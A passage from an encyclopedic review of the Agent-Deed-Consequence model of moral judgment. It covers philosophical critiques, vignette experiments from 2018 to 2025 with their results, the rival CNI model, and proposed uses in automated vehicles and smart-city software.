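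He places his reply in a naturalistic tradition that includes Dewey. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, Dewey looked for the justification of value judgments in human conduct rather than in a fixed source outside it, such as God's commands or pure reason. But Dewey also thought the function of value judgments is to guide conduct. By that standard, the model's defenders would need to show that people who consider all three components act better or resolve their problems better than people who don't.

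In *The Normative Implications of Recent Empirical Neuroethics Research on Moral Intuitions*, Dubljević (2021) distinguishes between natural facts, social facts and social constructs to argue that moral intuitions could provide a factual basis for ethics. The distinction matters for the ADC model because the habit of considering all three components could be a fixed part of human psychology or something that particular societies teach. Only a fixed habit would limit what people can be morally required to do.

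Dubljević concludes cautiously that the normative ambitions of models like his are "not necessarily always misguided". Berker could accept much of this, since he also allows neuroscience an indirect role in shaping moral conclusions. They differ more over who has to make the case. Dubljević leaves it to critics to show that the ADC model is normatively inadequate, whereas under Berker's argument, anyone who draws moral conclusions from psychology must state and defend a moral premise.

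### Deadlocked cases

The model might help with deadlocked disputes even if it is wrong about how people should judge. Racine's examples included cognition-enhancement drugs (Medical Xpress, 2014). Suppose three students disagree about taking a stimulant before an exam. One thinks only a dishonest person would do it, another sees no difference between a pill and a cup of coffee, and the third worries about side effects. If they separate the agent, the deed and the consequences, they may notice that they have been arguing about different things. Medical evidence could then settle the point about side effects, but the students would still have to decide whether a pill is like coffee and how much weight to give the side effects.

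Dubljević is more hopeful, because people who disagree about the basis of morality often agree about practical questions. He cites Germany's ethics code for automated driving. The philosopher Christoph Luetge reported that participants in the discussions behind the code disagreed considerably but reached a consensus on most practical questions. This is weak evidence that the ADC model is useful, though, since they reached their consensus by talking to one another.

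Lozano (2026) also treats discussion as central in *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation for Integrating Ethics into AI*, which is about clinical decision support systems, software that helps doctors with diagnosis and treatment. He thinks the ADC model improves in many respects on both rationalist and intuitionist accounts of moral judgment and could inform the ethical guidance such software gives. But he classes it as a descriptive model that does not propose how people should reflect on moral issues. He also describes the quick evaluation of a deed as based on social conventions that people learn as they grow up. If that is right, the D component could reflect a society's prejudices as easily as its sound moral rules.

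Lozano takes a normative basis from the discourse ethics of Karl-Otto Apel, Jürgen Habermas and Adela Cortina. Roughly, this theory holds that a norm is justified if everyone it affects could accept it in a free and reasoned discussion. Lozano wants the developers of clinical software to involve the people it affects, be open about how it works and make clear who is accountable for it. Lozano also wants the software to support human judgment and leave room for dialogue. On this view, data on how patients and doctors weigh character, duties and outcomes could inform the discussion, but the people affected would still have to agree on how the software should use the data.

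## Experiments on the model and its later uses, 2018 to 2026

Before 2018, the evidence for the ADC model came from experiments that other researchers had designed for other purposes. Dubljević and colleagues then ran the first direct test. They wanted stories closer to ordinary life than the trolley cases, in which they could change the agent, the deed and the consequences separately.

### Choosing the stories

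The researchers began with seven vignettes, short descriptions of situations whose details an experimenter varies. After four experts reviewed them, the researchers dropped one as implausible. Eighteen volunteers then thought aloud as they read the other six, and the researchers dropped two that kept causing confusion. Finally, members of philosophy mailing lists and networks rated how "bad", "immoral" or "wrong" the agent, the deed or the consequences were in each version. Only two vignettes passed this check, which required the negative version of each component to be rated worse than the positive one.

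One was the story of the husband who may have syphilis. In the other, a jewel thief hijacks a small plane at gunpoint. A martial arts instructor on board wants either to protect innocent people or to keep the stolen jewels. He either calms the thief down or cripples him with a blow to the neck. The pilot and the four passengers either survive or die.

Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first experiment, 525 people read all eight versions of the syphilis story in random order. In the second, 786 people read one version of each story. They rated how morally acceptable the man's conduct was, from 1 ("not at all") to 10 ("absolutely"), once for themselves and once for society. The two ratings were so similar that the researchers averaged them.

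### Each component mattered

The table shows how many points the positive version of each component added to the average rating.

| Story | Agent | Deed | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syphilis, experiment 1 | 1.86 | 4.44 | 0.55 |
| Syphilis, experiment 2 | 2.05 | 4.17 | 1.21 |
| Airplane, experiment 2 | 0.50 | 1.46 | 2.93 |

All nine effects were statistically significant and in the direction the model predicts. The agent results matter most, because the trolley experiments did not vary the agent's character. Participants' sex, age, education and social status made no significant difference.

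The deed had the largest effect in the syphilis story, and the consequences had the largest effect in the airplane story. Dubljević and colleagues concluded that the strength of each component depends on context. They had expected consequences to matter more when lives were at stake, but the stories differ in many other ways, so the experiment can't show that the stakes caused the difference.

### Comparing the formulas with the ratings

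These results show that a good agent, deed or outcome raises the rating. The formulas go further and predict a positive judgment in some mixed cases, such as the faithful husband who lies before a false alarm ([A+] [D−] [C+]).

The average rating for this husband follows from the published regression coefficients. In experiment 1, the version in which everything is negative averages 2.06. Being faithful adds 1.02, the false alarm adds 0.49, and their combination adds another 0.45, which gives 4.02. For experiment 2, the sum is 1.88 + 0.06 + 0.90 + 1.42 = 4.26. Both averages are below 5.5, the midpoint of the scale, although the formula predicts a positive judgment. In the airplane story, the same combination averages 4.10 + 0.90 + 3.60 − 0.31 = 8.29, well above the midpoint.

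The next table gives the averages for all eight combinations, calculated in the same way.

| Combination | Formula | Syphilis, exp. 1 | Syphilis, exp. 2 | Airplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [A+] [D+] [C+] | MJ+ | 8.8 | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| [A+] [D+] [C−] | MJ+ | 8.3 | 8.1 | 6.5 |
| [A+] [D−] [C+] | MJ+ | 4.0 | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| [A−] [D+] [C+] | MJ+ | 6.2 | 6.0 | 8.7 |
| [A+] [D−] [C−] | MJ− | 3.1 | 1.9 | 5.0 |
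| [A−] [D+] [C−] | Left open | 6.0 | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| [A−] [D−] [C+] | Left open | 2.5 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| [A−] [D−] [C−] | MJ− | 2.1 | 1.9 | 4.1 |

The scale marks no neutral point, so a rating of 4 could mean "somewhat acceptable". But no single dividing line between positive and negative makes the formulas fit both stories. A well-meaning instructor who cripples the thief and fails to save anyone averages 5.0, though the formula makes this case negative. The faithful husband who lies before a false alarm averages only 4.0 or 4.3, though the formula makes his case positive. The formulas could still hold if people draw the line in a different place for each story, but the model would then need to explain where they draw it.

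The table also gives averages for a case that the formulas don't settle, in which the husband tells the truth and both spouses become ill. In experiment 2, the faithful husband averages 8.1 and the unfaithful one 4.7, so the husband's character makes a large difference. In the corresponding case of the airplane story, where the instructor calms the thief and everyone dies, the average is 6.5 whatever the instructor's motive.

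### How the components affected one another

In both experiments, the husband's character mattered more when he told the truth. In the versions of experiment 1 that end in illness, being faithful raised his rating by 2.3 points if he told the truth and by 1.0 if he lied. The gap was larger in experiment 2, where being faithful raised his rating by 3.4 points if he told the truth and by almost nothing if he lied.

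Dubljević and colleagues suggest that telling the truth confirms that a faithful husband is a good person. Some pretest participants doubted the faithful husband who lied, saying he might have been loyal only because he never had a chance to cheat. They were using the deed to revise their opinion of the agent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people evaluate agent, deed and consequence separately and combine the evaluations only at the end.

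A good outcome also improved judgments of the lying husband more if he had been faithful. In the airplane story, calming the thief made less difference when everyone survived, and the reinforcing effect of good character and a good deed disappeared.

However, these interaction effects add little to the model's accuracy. In experiment 2, a sum of the three components accounts for 47% of the variation in ratings of the husband, and adding all the interactions raises this to 51%. For the airplane story, the figures are 34% and 35%. So a weighted sum describes the ratings almost as well, if each story has its own weights.

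### Do people's moral theories matter?

Participants in experiment 2 also completed the Preferences for Precepts Implied in Moral Theories (PPIMT), a 15-item questionnaire that measures how far a person favours the precepts of each of the three theories. Respondents say, for example, how important it is whether the people involved have good intentions, respect certain duties, or cause happiness or suffering. In the pretest, philosophers who identified with a theory tended to score higher on its five items.

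If each theory grew out of one component, one might expect people who favour a theory to react more strongly to its component. The researchers tested all 18 pairings of theory and component across the two stories, and three were statistically significant. People who favoured virtue ethics reacted more to the husband's character, and people who favoured consequentialism reacted more to the outcome of the hijacking. But people who favoured deontology also reacted more to the outcome of the hijacking, and they did not react more to the deed in either story.

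Chance alone would probably produce about one significant result in 18 tests. Only the link between consequentialism and the outcome of the hijacking was strong enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Dubljević and colleagues also advise caution about these results. They suggest that deontology's instruction to ignore consequences may make people notice consequences more.

### Weaknesses of the 2018 experiments

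The ratings can't show whether people judged quickly or unconsciously, and the question began with "Taking all circumstances into consideration", which encourages careful thought about every detail. Dubljević and his co-authors relied on earlier research for the claim that moral judgment is mostly fast and unconscious.

Participants were then asked how acceptable "what the man did" was, a wording that directs attention to the deed. The wording may have increased the effect of the husband's lie, but it can't fully explain the results, because consequences mattered more in the airplane story.

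The agent component also differs between the stories, from a single motive for the instructor to years of loyalty or infidelity for the husband. Infidelity may also affect how people see the outcome, since an unfaithful husband could have caught syphilis during an affair and would then be to blame for his wife's illness.

Another problem is that most people may not think the instructor is wrong to cripple an armed hijacker, even though the philosophers in the pretest rated this as worse than calming him down. If so, the story has no clearly negative deed, which might explain why even its worst version averages 4.1.

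Dubljević and colleagues addressed some possible objections. People who read all eight versions in experiment 1 could easily see what the researchers were varying, but the main results for the husband were similar in experiment 2, where each person read only one. They defended their use of Mechanical Turk by citing evidence that its users are more representative than students. They also acknowledged that all their participants came from one Western society and described the first experiment as a "proof of principle".

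### Drug use at work

Sattler, Dubljević and Racine (2023) used a broader sample in *Cooperative behavior in the workplace*, surveying 1,349 employed people from a panel designed to represent the German population. Each person read one version of a story about Alexandra, who works at a company in financial difficulty and has a reputation for being either dedicated or lazy. To prepare for a day of group work, she either reads the relevant documents or takes a small dose of the illegal amphetamine "speed". Her group's ideas then turn out either much better or much worse than the other groups'.

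Participants rated the acceptability of what she did from 1 to 10. The deed again had the largest effect, with an average of 5.82 when she read the documents and 2.68 when she took the drug. A dedicated Alexandra averaged 4.50 and a lazy one 3.99. Good results averaged 4.88 and bad ones 3.61. (The published table appears to swap the last of these averages with its standard deviation, since only 3.61 fits the overall average of 4.25.)

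Once Alexandra had taken the drug, neither her character nor her group's success made a significant difference. The regression predicts an average rating of about 2.8 for a dedicated Alexandra who took speed and helped her group succeed, a case with the same formula as the faithful husband who lies before a false alarm. It predicts about 5.1 for a dedicated Alexandra who read the documents but whose group did badly. Both ratings are below the midpoint, although both cases are positive under the formula.

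Sattler and colleagues suggest that people may see success after drug use as undeserved. The workplace result limits the 2018 article's conclusion that no single component made both of the others irrelevant, because a bad enough deed seems to have done so in that story.

The researchers also asked whether participants would want to work with Alexandra. People who found her conduct more acceptable were more willing to work with her (correlation 0.70). Her group's results had a larger effect on this willingness than on moral judgment, perhaps because people want colleagues who succeed.

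### A test in Iran

Dubljević, Racine or both worked on all the tests described so far. Taqipanahi, Erfani Haromi and colleagues (2025), who were from outside their group, adapted the syphilis story to study stigma in Iran. In *Moral violations lead to demeaning*, they asked 272 Iranians about a person with a drug addiction who may have caught HIV from shared needles. The person either lies to their spouse or tells the truth, and either it is a false alarm or both spouses become ill.

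On a scale from 1 to 9, ratings of lying averaged 1.85 when the couple became ill and 2.75 when they were healthy. Ratings of telling the truth averaged 7.30 and 7.68, respectively. Both the deed and the consequences had significant effects, and the deed's effect was about as dominant as in the original story. This suggests that the importance of honesty in this story is not limited to Americans or to users of Mechanical Turk.

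The study can't show whether character matters, because the person is the same in every version. Taqipanahi and colleagues also interpret the model differently than its creators do. They treat a person's moral character as something people infer from deeds and consequences, not as a separate influence on the judgment.

### Good and bad drivers

Dubljević's group has also tested the model on everyday driving. In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) surveyed 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. In one story, a caring or abusive parent is driving a child to school. The parent either stops at a yellow light or speeds up to get through before it turns red, and the child either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor accident. In the other story, a man is taking his mother's cat to the vet.

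All three components affected the ratings. Obeying the traffic rules raised them by 2.73 points, a good outcome raised them by 1.08, and the effect of character fell in between. But in the story about the cat, the components explained almost none of the variation in ratings, so the clear results came from the school run. The philosophers' preferred moral theories made no significant difference to how they weighed the components. Pflanzer and colleagues welcome this as a sign that people with different theories could agree on rules for automated vehicles, but it counts against a close link between each theory and one component.

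*Goodness behind a wheel* describes two further experiments. In the first, 457 scholars who had submitted work to a bioethics journal judged slightly adapted versions of the same two stories, in either text or video. Good character raised ratings by 2.39 points and a good outcome by 1.05, but obeying the rules had no significant overall effect.

There was no overall effect because the two formats gave opposite results. People who watched the videos rated obeying the rules 1.66 points higher than breaking them, but people who read the stories rated it 1.37 points lower. The result for text contradicts the 2025 study, which used very similar stories and participants. The researchers have no compelling explanation, but they suggest that readers may have seen driving past a stop sign as a minor breach of convention.

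In the second experiment, 146 students watched traffic scenes in a room with 360-degree projection. All three components had the predicted effects, but character had by far the largest. In the students' personal ratings, it made a difference of 3.27 points, compared with 0.88 for obeying the rules and 0.73 for a good outcome. The authors acknowledge that they used extreme characters, such as an abusive parent, which may have made character seem more important than it would in ordinary traffic.

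Across these studies, each component has had the largest effect in at least one story. This supports the claim that people can respond to all three, but it does not establish a general ranking of their importance.

### The CNI model

A widely used alternative, the CNI model, measures sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). Bertram Gawronski and colleagues introduced it in 2017 because a refusal to push the stranger in a trolley case doesn't by itself show whether someone is following a moral rule or simply prefers to do nothing.

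Researchers using the CNI model give people four kinds of dilemma. A moral norm either forbids the action or requires it, and the benefits of acting are either greater or smaller than the costs. As Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, explain, the model assumes that a person answers on the basis of consequences with probability *C*. If not, the person follows the norm with probability *N*. If neither happens, the person chooses inaction with probability *I*. For a case like the footbridge, where a norm forbids an action that would do more good than harm, the probability of acting is therefore:

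*C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*)

The other three kinds of dilemma have similar equations, and researchers estimate *C*, *N* and *I* from people's answers to all four.

The CNI model has no term for the agent, so it can't explain why people judge a faithful husband and an unfaithful one differently. But it can separate respect for a norm from reluctance to act, which the ADC model does not. In the CNI model, each answer depends on either consequences, a norm or a preference about acting, whereas the ADC model combines all its components in every judgment. Researchers have mostly used the CNI model to study choices between action and inaction, so a direct comparison would need an experiment that also varied the agent.

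The CNI model also has difficulty with changing weights. It assumes that *C* and *N* stay the same across the four kinds of dilemma, but Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer report that this assumption is false. Saving five lives, for example, may not engage people's concern for consequences to the same degree as sparing someone mild discomfort. In their earlier work, they added an option to skip a dilemma, and the best-fitting version of the model had eight parameters instead of four.

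### Automated driving and smart cities

NC State's *Study Offers Insight Into How People Judge Good From Bad* (2018) suggested that the first experiments could inform the design of artificial intelligence, and in 2020 Dubljević proposed using the model in automated vehicles. His group has since adapted the components to traffic. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, the deed is whether a vehicle obeys traffic rules, and the consequence is a safe arrival or a collision. Since a vehicle has no character, its goals and driving style, such as how sharply it brakes, take the place of the agent. Pflanzer and colleagues propose replacing the plus and minus signs with numbers from 0 to 1 and giving each component a weight. They would also use expected consequences instead of actual ones, because a vehicle must act before it knows the outcome. These changes would fill some of the gaps in the original formulas,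 but designers would still have to choose the weights, which in the experiments differed between stories and even between text and video.

Daniel Shussett and Dubljević extended the model to smart cities, which automate services such as traffic signals, according to NC State's *How to Make ‘Smart City’ Technologies Behave Ethically* (2025). They express the model in deontic logic, which formalizes what is required, permitted or forbidden, so that programmers can build it into software. They also treat cities, and teams of people and AI systems, as group agents, so the agent no longer has to be one person. In Dubljević's example, a traffic system should give a green light to an ambulance with flashing lights, but not to a driver who has put flashing lights on an ordinary car to get through traffic faster. The logic can express this rule, but the system also needs a reliable way to tell the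 two vehicles apart. Shussett says the next step is to test the model in simulations of several technologies before trying it in a real city.
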